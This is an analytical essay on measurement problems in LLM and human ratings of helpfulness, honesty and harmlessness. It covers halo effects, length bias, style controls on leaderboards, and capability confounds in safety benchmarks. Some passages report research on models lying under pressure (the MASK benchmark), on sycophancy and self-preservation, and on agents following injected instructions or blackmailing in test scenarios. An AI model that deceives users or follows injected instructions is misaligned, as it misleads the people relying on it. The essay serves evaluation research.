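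The average correlation between residuals, the measure of halo described earlier, had a mean of 0.26 across the 12 judges. It ranged from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Before the adjustment for quality, strictness and difficulty, the average correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79.

The planned comparison used trained people who had scored two sets of English essays. Their halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other, and 0.148 overall. The LLM judges' mean was 0.116 higher than the overall figure, just above the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. On this evidence, LLM judges seemed somewhat more prone to halo than people.

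But the judges and the people had scored different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the people, and analysed all the raters together. This reversed the result:

| Essays | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
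| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. On set 8, two judges fell between the two people.

The second comparison is fairer but still doesn't show that people are worse. The analysis included eleven judges but only two people, which can make the people's halo look larger, as explained earlier. Sunkavalli also added this check only after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the comparison with a preregistered plan.

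These figures also may not carry over to helpfulness and honesty. Raters can judge an essay's grammar and organisation mostly from the essay itself, but they often need evidence from outside an answer to judge its honesty, such as whether a cited paper exists. A rater who can't check may rely more on a general impression, so halo could be stronger in honesty ratings than in essay scores.

The evidence on safety ratings is more limited. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six LLM judges answer yes-or-no questions about a response's safety, helpfulness, warnings and three other qualities. The researchers then translated the responses into five languages to see whether the verdicts changed. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.83 on warnings, 0.46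 on safety and 0.34 on helpfulness, where 1 is perfect.

These figures are only weak evidence that Gemini distinguishes between the criteria. If one impression drove every verdict, translation would probably affect them all about equally, but this measure of consistency can also be low merely because nearly all the verdicts are the same. Gemini's verdicts on helpfulness matched in 92% of comparisons despite the consistency score of 0.34.

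### One request for each criterion

Asking an LLM judge about each criterion in a separate request tests for halo and is also the simplest remedy. Sunkavalli tried this with the six cheapest judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

Halving the halo's share of each rating reduces its share of the total score by less than half. In the earlier model of a general impression, an impression that accounts for 31% of each of five ratings accounts for 69% of their sum, and one that accounts for 16% of each rating accounts for 49% of the sum. These shares apply to what is left after adjusting for essay quality.

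Some of the improvement may also come from random variation, because the judges ran at a setting that makes their replies differ between runs. If a reply starts with a harsh score, its later scores may be harsh too. Scoring each criterion in a separate request makes this variation independent between scores, which lowers the correlations even if the judge forms the same impression of the essay every time. The test was small and was not part of the original plan, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

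Feuer and colleagues had judges on Arena-Hard score correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed greatly, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. They conclude that scoring the criteria together did not cause the problems they found.

This result is compatible with the drop in halo in the essay audit. If a judge's impressions of single answers are partly random, they mostly cancel out over 500 questions, so removing them hardly affects the order of the models. If the judge consistently likes one model's manner, that preference affects the ratings even when each criterion is rated in a separate request. The order would also stay the same if some models really were better on all three criteria. Training depends on differences between single answers, so separate requests could improve it even where they would not improve a leaderboard.

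### Does separate scoring make judges more accurate?

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares separate requests with whole-rubric scoring on more recent models. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each made 5,003 judgements with each method on nine human-rated datasets, including HelpSteer2.

With three judges and nine sets, there were 27 comparisons of accuracy. In 16 of them the two methods were within five percentage points of each other, and in seven the result was inconclusive. The other four showed clear differences:

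- Scoring the whole rubric was 5.9 points more accurate for Luna and 6.1 points more accurate for Gemini on essays by learners of English.
- Scoring one criterion at a time was 5.3 points more accurate for Luna on long answers to questions, and 4.5 points more accurate for Gemini on HelpSteer2.

Only the two gains for whole-rubric scoring remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. The results therefore do not show that separate requests generally bring a judge closer to human ratings.

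The method did change many individual verdicts, but so did repeating the same request on a tenth of the material.

| Judge | Verdicts that differed between the two methods | Verdicts that differed when a whole-rubric request was repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek | 22.6% | 12.1% |

More than half of the method's apparent effect could therefore be ordinary inconsistency. The two main runs were also eight days apart, and the providers may have updated the models in between.

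Accuracy is an imperfect test of whether a judge separates the criteria, because the human ratings may themselves contain a halo effect. In HelpSteer2, a judge that gave every answer the same score for correctness as for helpfulness would match the human ratings well, and might look more accurate than one that distinguished the two. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* acknowledges that the HelpSteer2 labels partly reflect something other than the named criterion. A predictor that ignored the answers was right 60.0% of the time on that dataset, more often than any of the three judges under either method.

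Rating each criterion in a separate request took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini. The extra cost may be worth it for a developer who needs distinct scores for honesty and helpfulness, even if accuracy doesn't improve.

They can't remove overlap that the definitions create, such as that in UltraFeedback, which already has a separate scoring template for each criterion.

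### A different rater for each criterion

A developer could go further and give each criterion to a different rater. If the raters' overall impressions are independent, they partly cancel out when the ratings are combined. Suppose an impression accounts for half the variance in each rating, and a composite combines three criteria that are otherwise uncorrelated. With one rater, the impression accounts for 75% of the composite's variance. With three raters who score one criterion each, their impressions together account for 50%.

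LLM judges may be too alike for this to work well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tests Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities instead of written judgements. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50%. Judges from three different companies could therefore form almost the same impression of an answer.

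The same rater can also judge each criterion separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues had annotators compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a different model on each set of preferences. If a question was dangerous, an annotator could prefer a detailed answer for helpfulness and a refusal for harmlessness. With a single overall preference, the annotator would have had to decide how much harm the extra help was worth. But a halo effect can still occur when the same person makes both comparisons after reading the same text.

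Assigning each criterion to a different person would prevent this but would cost more. To keep three ratings for each of HelpSteer2's five criteria, 15 people instead of three would have to read every answer.

If the developer only wants a fairer composite, adding independent readers matters more than how the criteria are divided among them. In the three-criterion example, the impressions' share falls from 75% to 50% whether three people each score one criterion or each score all three and have their scores averaged. The averaging also reduces random error. Splitting the criteria is more useful for finding out whether people can tell honesty from helpfulness.

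## How much of the overlap is a preference for length and style?

A longer answer can earn higher marks on several criteria even when the extra text adds nothing, and the composite score then sums those increases. Lists, headings and other features of style can have the same effect.

### A small preference, added four times

Suppose length correlates at 0.3 with each of four criteria that otherwise have nothing in common. It accounts for 0.3² = 9% of the variance in each rating, and it makes any two of the ratings correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the ratings are standardised and equally weighted, the variance of their sum is 4 + 12 × 0.09 = 5.08, and the covariance of length with the sum is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Therefore:

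correlation of length with the sum = 1.2 / √5.08 = 0.53

Length now accounts for 28% of the variance in the composite, about three times its share of any single rating.

| Length's correlation with each criterion | Correlation between any two criteria | Length's correlation with the sum of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

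A preference for length can thus strongly affect the composite without making the criteria look alike. Few people would worry about a correlation of 0.09 between two criteria. Length would have to correlate at about 0.95 with both helpfulness and honesty to produce the running example's correlation of 0.9 by itself.

### Human ratings in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

The link between length and helpfulness was much weaker among human raters in the HelpSteer datasets. Verbosity correlated with helpfulness at 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. The correlations between the number of characters in the answer and helpfulness were similar, at 0.20 and 0.08.

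Based on these figures, length can explain very little of the overlap. If verbosity correlated as strongly with correctness as it does with helpfulness, it would contribute about 0.07 to the correlation of 0.85 between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer. In HelpSteer2, it would contribute less than 0.01 to the correlation of 0.94.

Wang and colleagues take the drop in correlation as a sign that verbosity influenced the HelpSteer2 annotators less. But the answers were also three times as long on average, at 1,493 characters instead of 497. A longer answer often supplies something the others lack when most are terse, but less often when most are already full. The verbosity scores also varied less in HelpSteer2, but that alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.21.

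A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a preference about length, because it measures only straight-line relationships. If raters marked down both very short and very long answers, the two effects could cancel out. The verbosity scale also depends on the prompt, so two answers of the same length can get different scores. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, "yes" alone counts as succinct, and adding an explanation makes the answer verbose.

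The instructions may have helped limit the preference for length. The HelpSteer2 annotators also compared the two answers to each prompt and explained their choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes these comparisons and the annotation guidelines, which put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Annotators had to penalise unnecessary verbosity and prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers.

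A language model then classified the written explanations, labeling 61.4% as discussing correctness, 23.6% as discussing verbosity, and 5.9% as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. The team attributes these results to its guidance to focus on the "substance" of answers. But the explanations record only what annotators were aware of and chose to mention. An annotator who preferred an answer for its polish may sincerely believe they chose it for its accuracy. The guidelines also explicitly reward good formatting, so some preference for style in these comparisons is deliberate.

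### Verbosity in a reward model

Reward models may depend on length more than careful human raters do. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They report that most of the scores were "highly correlated with verbosity", although they don't give the correlations. To correct for this, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others before combining them.

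This finding concerns a model's predictions. The people or language models that supplied the training ratings may have separated the qualities better than the model does. ArmoRM computes all 19 scores from one internal representation of an answer, taken from an earlier reward model trained on overall preferences. If that representation mixes length with quality, every score can partly reflect length. The verbosity score is also a prediction, so part of its correlation with the other scores may come from shared prediction errors.

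### Apologies and padding in safety judgements

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) used edited answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics to test whether surface cues alone lead 11 LLM judges to prefer an answer. The judges included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 models that are now well out of date.

In one test, each judge compared an answer with a slightly altered copy and decided which was safer. The correct verdict was always a tie. The table shows the altered copy's win percentage minus its loss percentage for the judges at each extreme.

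| Alteration | Judge most against it | Judge most in favour |
|---|---|---|
| An apology at the start | −49 | +97 |
| An invented source | −48 | +2 |
| Longer wording with the same meaning | −25 | +8 |
| A closing offer of further help | −17 | +10 |

The apology had by far the largest effect. In one example, the altered answer begins with an apology and a refusal, then gives tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. Refusals of dangerous requests often begin with an apology, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety even when dangerous content follows.

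Seven of the 11 judges preferred the shorter wording, and two of the other four had almost no preference. In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models. Lengthening one model's answers changed its win rate by less than 2.5 percentage points for every judge, while adding apologies changed it by at least 10 points for five judges.

So these judges did not generally reward padding, at least when judging safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that researchers in earlier studies of verbosity lengthened answers in ways that could also change their quality. Some of the preference for longer answers in those studies may have been a preference for more information.

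The study doesn't show how these cues affect the correlation between criteria, because the judges rated only safety. A surface cue produces a positive correlation only when it moves both ratings in the same direction. An apology, for example, might raise a harmlessness rating while lowering a helpfulness rating, which would make the two criteria look more opposed than they are.

### Predicting preferences without reading for meaning

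In the study of edited scientific claims described earlier, Chen and colleagues also tested how well a program could guess published preferences from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation, formatting, hedging words and short strings of characters. They used five public datasets. Four of these record which of two answers is better, so random guessing would be right half the time on them.

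| Dataset | Origin of the preferences | Preferences guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Pairs built with a known better answer | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Pairs built with a known better answer | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Pairs built with a known better answer | 54.7% |

The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers. The program's agreement with these human ratings was only 0.068, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 on the other four datasets when it saw one answer at a time. The low agreement on HelpSteer2 fits the low correlation between verbosity and helpfulness in that dataset.

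A stronger model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate, so the program could guess voters' choices correctly even if they cared only about accuracy. The 67.4% for MT-Bench therefore doesn't show that voters chose answers for their appearance, and Chen and colleagues say that they can't separate the two explanations. The program's result on RM-Bench is closest to chance because the benchmark's designers wrote each answer at three levels of style and compared every combination, so style is little help in guessing which answer is better.

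The program also learned patterns specific to each dataset. In the two cases where Chen and colleagues could train it on one dataset and test it on another, its agreement with the labels was only 0.16 and 0.11. If all raters shared the same preference for long answers, what the program learned should have transferred better.

RewardBench was designed to prevent reward models from succeeding simply by favouring longer answers. But in the published pairs, the better answer is the shorter one 59.7% of the time, so a reward model can gain by favouring short answers instead.

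Length bias may have affected the HelpSteer2 reward model. When Wang and colleagues tested one version on RewardBench, they searched for the weights that scored best and gave verbosity a weight of −0.4. A negative weight could correct a bias towards long answers, but it could also raise the score by matching the benchmark's bias towards short ones.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no preference for length in 21 more recent LLM judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that verbosity bias is now much less of a practical concern, but warn that they used only one set of instructions and one measure of length.

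The reported correlations with length are surprisingly low. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in either direction. The judges agreed with 79% to 85% of the human votes that weren't ties, and surface form predicts those votes fairly well. Unless the surface features that predict votes have little to do with length, even an unbiased judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length. How the correlations were calculated may therefore explain part of the result.

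### How leaderboards control for length and style

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) introduced a statistical correction for length.

*RainbowPO* (2024) summarises the steps. For each model, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The analyst then sets the length difference to zero and averages the new predictions. This average estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been the same length as the baseline's.

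The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. Proprietary models generally moved up the ranking because their answers were often shorter. The closer agreement is useful evidence for the correction, but Chatbot Arena's voters may like long answers too.

Chatbot Arena added its own control a few months later, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. The leaderboard already used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. The control adds a term for style. With length alone, the formula is:

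log(odds that A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + γ × length difference

Here γ measures how much voters favour the longer answer. To calculate the length difference, LMSYS divides the gap between the two lengths by their sum and then normalises the result. Before normalising, a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) is therefore 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40.

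The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised differences are in standard deviations, a length advantage of one standard deviation gives an otherwise equal model a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times as large. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so this higher coefficient included some of the effect of length.

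Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places.

LMArena has since published the ranking code for the leaderboard, now called Arena, in *Arena-Rank*, which includes an example of the style-controlled leaderboard. According to Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the company releases a fraction of its data and has logged all changes to the method since July 2025. Outsiders can therefore rerun the rankings on the released votes with and without the style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a second leaderboard based on user votes, which controls for length, formatting and loading time. Controlling for loading time is the easiest to justify, because loading time isn't part of the answer.

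### When the longer answer is better

A regression can't separate a preference for longer answers from a preference for what the extra text contains. Suppose voters don't favor length itself, and each useful step in an explanation adds 50 words to an answer and 0.2 to its log-odds of winning. A model whose answers include two more steps than its rival's should win about 60% of the time. But the regression attributes the 0.2 to the 50 extra words, so adjusting for length subtracts 0.4 for the model's extra 100 words and rates the two models as equal.

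LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly.

An experiment in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) suggests how large the error can be. GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval questions in several styles. Both people and an LLM judge compared these answers with the standard baseline answers and with baseline answers of similar length.

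| Style of answer | People, standard baseline | Judge, standard baseline | Judge after length control | Judge, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| Written for quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 57.8% |

After a regression controlled for length, the answers written for quality appeared no better than the baseline, although people had preferred them two thirds of the time. Some of that preference depended on length, since the judge's win rate for these answers fell from 70.2% to 57.8% when the baseline answers were about as long. But the regression lowered the win rate by another 8 points, and it put the concise answers' win rate about 7 points higher than the direct comparison did.

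Comparing answers of similar length avoids having to predict the result at equal length. But it requires baseline answers of several lengths, and it still gives a model no credit for choosing a length that suits the question.

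## Do more capable models simply score higher on everything?

Capability, like length, can raise several scores at once. It can make a model's answers both more useful and more accurate. If it also helps the model recognise dangerous requests, the model's average ratings for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all rise, and a composite of those averages counts capability three times.

### A general factor in capability tests

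*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. Two benchmarks that each load 0.76 on that factor, and share nothing else, would have a correlation of 0.76², or about 0.58.

Researchers call the tendency of some models to score higher across many tests a general capability factor, after the general factor psychologists find in human intelligence tests. The factor describes how models differ, and doesn't show that each model has one underlying ability. Larger models trained on more data may improve at many separate skills at once.

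In an earlier analysis of 29 models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in a text). But these factors overlapped too. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning, 0.43 with language modelling, and 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

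### Safety tests that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety tests measure anything beyond general capability. They used the title word to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress. For example, a company might train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a truthfulness test as a safety advance.

They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used each model's score on the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety test, reversing the scores on some tests so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

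| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that an LLM judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.31 |
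| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, and concluded that around half of the safety tests were strongly correlated with capability. Random scores would also correlate weakly with capability, so a low correlation doesn't make a test good.

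These figures allow a rough estimate of how much capability affects a composite. Suppose a leaderboard uses MT-Bench for helpfulness, TruthfulQA for honesty and the human-written jailbreaks for harmlessness, and adds the standardised scores with equal weights. If the tests share only capability, helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 0.79 × 0.81 = 0.64, and harmlessness has a correlation of about −0.25 with each. The variance of the composite is then 3.27, and capability's share of it is:

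(0.79 + 0.81 − 0.31)² / 3.27 = 0.50

Half the variance in this "helpful, honest and harmless" score would therefore reflect capability. The effective weights would be 43% for helpfulness, 42% for honesty and 15% for harmlessness.

The choice of formula can also bring capability into a safety score. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is part of Askell and colleagues' definition of honesty. One common measure is the Brier score, which adds two terms:

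squared calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is the model's actual accuracy at a given level of confidence, and a lower total is better. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. In tests of chat models, Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based on calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

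They tested models that are now well out of date, but the more recent *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also found a mixed pattern. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with knowledge tests as with each other. Scores on many ethics and bias tests also rose with capability, while scores on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour had strong negative correlations with it. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

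Scores on BBQ, a bias test, may also depend on reasoning ability. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

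### Separating honesty from accuracy

TruthfulQA rewards a model for knowing the truth, so it can't show whether the model says what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone else believe it. Under this definition, a model that repeats a mistaken belief is inaccurate but honest.

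Each of the 1,500 test cases concerns a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and has three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for instance in a press release.
2. Neutral questions ask for the same fact three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
3. An LLM judge extracts the claim from each reply. A program then compares the statement under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

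Models that knew more facts tended to lie more under pressure. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. Of the ten well-known models whose lie rates the paper lists, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%.

The scoring may exaggerate the second result. A case can't count as a lie when the model has no consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each lie in 40% of the cases where they have a consistent belief. If the smaller model has one in 50% of cases and the larger in 90%, their overall lie rates are 20% and 36%. The larger model gets a worse honesty score, although both are equally likely to contradict a belief they hold.

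Even so, MASK gives little reason to expect honesty to improve with scale as accuracy does. In the composite above, replacing TruthfulQA with MASK as the "honesty" measure would reduce capability's share of the variance from 50% to less than 1%, if training compute is a fair stand-in for capability. More capable models would then no longer tend to score higher on the composite. This comparison is rough because the correlations come from different sets of models.

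### One judge and 37 behaviours

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found a much stronger common factor in safety scores. It tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, protecting privacy and accepting correction. In one scenario, a user with a flawed business plan claims to have worked at a startup accelerator and presses the model to withdraw its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5.

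Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for the next, and parallel analysis kept only the first. The main exception was self-preservation, which had a loading of −0.11 on it.

Cronbach's alpha was 0.978, but this adds little to the evidence for a single factor, because alpha rises with the number of items. With 37 behaviours, even an average correlation of 0.2 between them would give an alpha of 0.90.

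Petrova and Burden also compared each model's score on the component with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability. The correlation was 0.72, so capability could account for about 52% of the variance in the component. Only 19 models had both scores, so the correlation is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.88.

Capability is unlikely to explain all the agreement between behaviours. Suppose the behaviours share one general factor, which accounts for 54% of the variance in each, and capability accounts for 52% of that factor. Capability then contributes 0.54 × 0.52 = 0.28 to the average correlation. Among equally capable models, the behaviours would still have a correlation of:

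(0.54 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.36

Some of the rest may come from safety training, since a developer that works hard on one behaviour probably works on others too. The judge could also have contributed.

### Agent-safety tests that disagree

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, got a very different result with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They ran up to 22 models on four existing benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges which are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task it completes.

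Only five models have AgentDojo results, so the main comparison covers 18 models on the other three benchmarks. A model could rank near the top on one benchmark and near the bottom on another. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and parallel analysis of the models' ranks retained no common factors.

The study also shows how easily a small sample can suggest a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation between AgentHarm scores and the share of harmless records that models correctly accepted on R-Judge was +0.02. With only seven models it was −0.64, which suggested that models that refused harmful tasks also tended to wrongly reject harmless records. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

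Capability had no consistent relationship with safety either. The researchers measured capability with MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. But its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, and −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40.

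### Why the two studies differ

| | Petrova and Burden | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 24 | 18 |
| Safety measures | 37 behaviours | 3 benchmarks |
| Scoring | One LLM judge, one scale from 1 to 5 | A different method for each benchmark |
| Typical correlation | Mean of 0.54 | Median of 0.22 |
| Factors kept by parallel analysis | 1 | 0 |

The studies scored models differently. In the agent study, fixed rules scored InjecAgent, an LLM judge scored AgentHarm, and R-Judge compared the model's own verdicts with known labels, so one scorer's preference couldn't raise a model's results on all three. The wording of Petrova and Burden's scale could also have linked behaviours, because it defines a 5 for every behaviour as an answer that is "appropriate and helpful". A generally helpful model may therefore score higher on all 37.

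Desai and colleagues provide more direct evidence that scoring methods matter. They compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and predicted the correlation between each pair of tests from whether the two had the same subject and whether both or neither used an LLM judge. The coefficient was 0.53 for a shared scoring method and −0.06 for a shared subject. A halo effect could explain this result, but so could differences in how well models write free-form answers, which are what LLM judges score. Those differences may exist whoever scores the answers.

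The benchmarks in the agent study also had narrower targets and tested different skills, such as spotting danger in a record of someone else's actions and resisting it in one's own. Random error in the scores is a less likely explanation for the disagreement, because when Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items in half, the two halves ranked the models very similarly.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in capability. AgentHarm gives a good safety score to an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored as the safest of the 18 models on this measure, but it accepted the fewest harmless R-Judge records and came second to last on InjecAgent. A lack of skill may therefore raise one safety score while lowering another, which would hide any general tendency to behave safely.

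Other studies suggest that the answer depends heavily on how broad a range of behavior is measured. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked only at refusals of harmful requests, using 61 configurations of 16 models. On their main dataset, the first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, so models that refused one type of request generally refused others. On another dataset it was only 3.3 times the second, which they considered borderline evidence for a single dimension.

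*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed a wider range of tests and needed three factors to describe 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. The factors for truthfulness and for strictness in refusing requests were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

Refusal tests can thus cause double counting that is unrelated to capability. Scores on two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89. A plain average of the eight benchmarks would reward strictness several times and penalise it once, through a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model could raise such an average by refusing more requests indiscriminately.

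### Testing for the judge's halo

Each of Petrova and Burden's scenarios tests only one behaviour, so a good impression of one conversation can't directly raise a model's scores on the other 36 behaviours. A halo effect could still raise its scores across behaviours if the judge liked the model's manner in every conversation.

Petrova and Burden checked the judge against people on 50 conversations and found a correlation of 0.84 between their scores. They agreed less about the reasons. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between the judge and the human majority was 0.69 on which good behaviours an answer showed, but only 0.11 on which bad ones. This could reflect a general impression of each answer that people and the judge share, but the lists of behaviours could also have been ambiguous.

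A stronger test would have a second LLM judge score the same conversations. Suppose the two judges' scores correlate at 0.80 when they rate the same behaviour and at 0.34, on average, when they rate different behaviours. The method in the section on detection then estimates the true correlation between behaviours at 0.34/0.80, or 0.43. The first judge's bias for or against particular models would account for 0.54 − 0.34 = 0.20, or 20%, of the variance in its scores.

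Two LLM judges may share biases, so the researchers should also score some behaviours without a judge. A program can check whether an agent deleted a file or revealed a private address. The researchers could also have a language model rewrite all the answers in one plain style before the judge reads them. If the correlations between behaviours then fell, style probably contributed to the original correlations, provided people had checked that the rewriting didn't change what the answers said or did.

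### Should shared capability be removed?

Somebody choosing a chatbot has little reason to care whether a model avoids falsehoods because it knows more or because its developer trained it specifically to be truthful, since they get fewer false answers either way. Removing capability from the score could even lead them to choose the worse model.

Suppose model A is 1.5 standard deviations above average in capability and 1.1 above average in truthfulness, while model B is 1.0 below average in capability and 0.6 below in truthfulness. With the correlation of 0.81 between capability and TruthfulQA scores, the predicted truthfulness scores are about 1.2 for A and −0.8 for B. A does slightly worse than predicted and B slightly better, so B would rank higher on truthfulness adjusted for capability, even though it gives more false answers.

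The argument for removing the effect of capability from a score is stronger when the score is meant to measure progress in safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al.) argues that a problem that shrinks as models become more capable needs less attention from safety researchers than one that persists or gets worse. A higher TruthfulQA score from a larger model is also poor evidence that its developer did any safety work.

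More capable models are not necessarily safer overall, because greater capability includes more knowledge that could help someone make weapons. A composite score that rewards capability through both helpfulness and truthfulness, but has no criterion for dangerous abilities, counts the benefits of capability twice and leaves out a serious risk.

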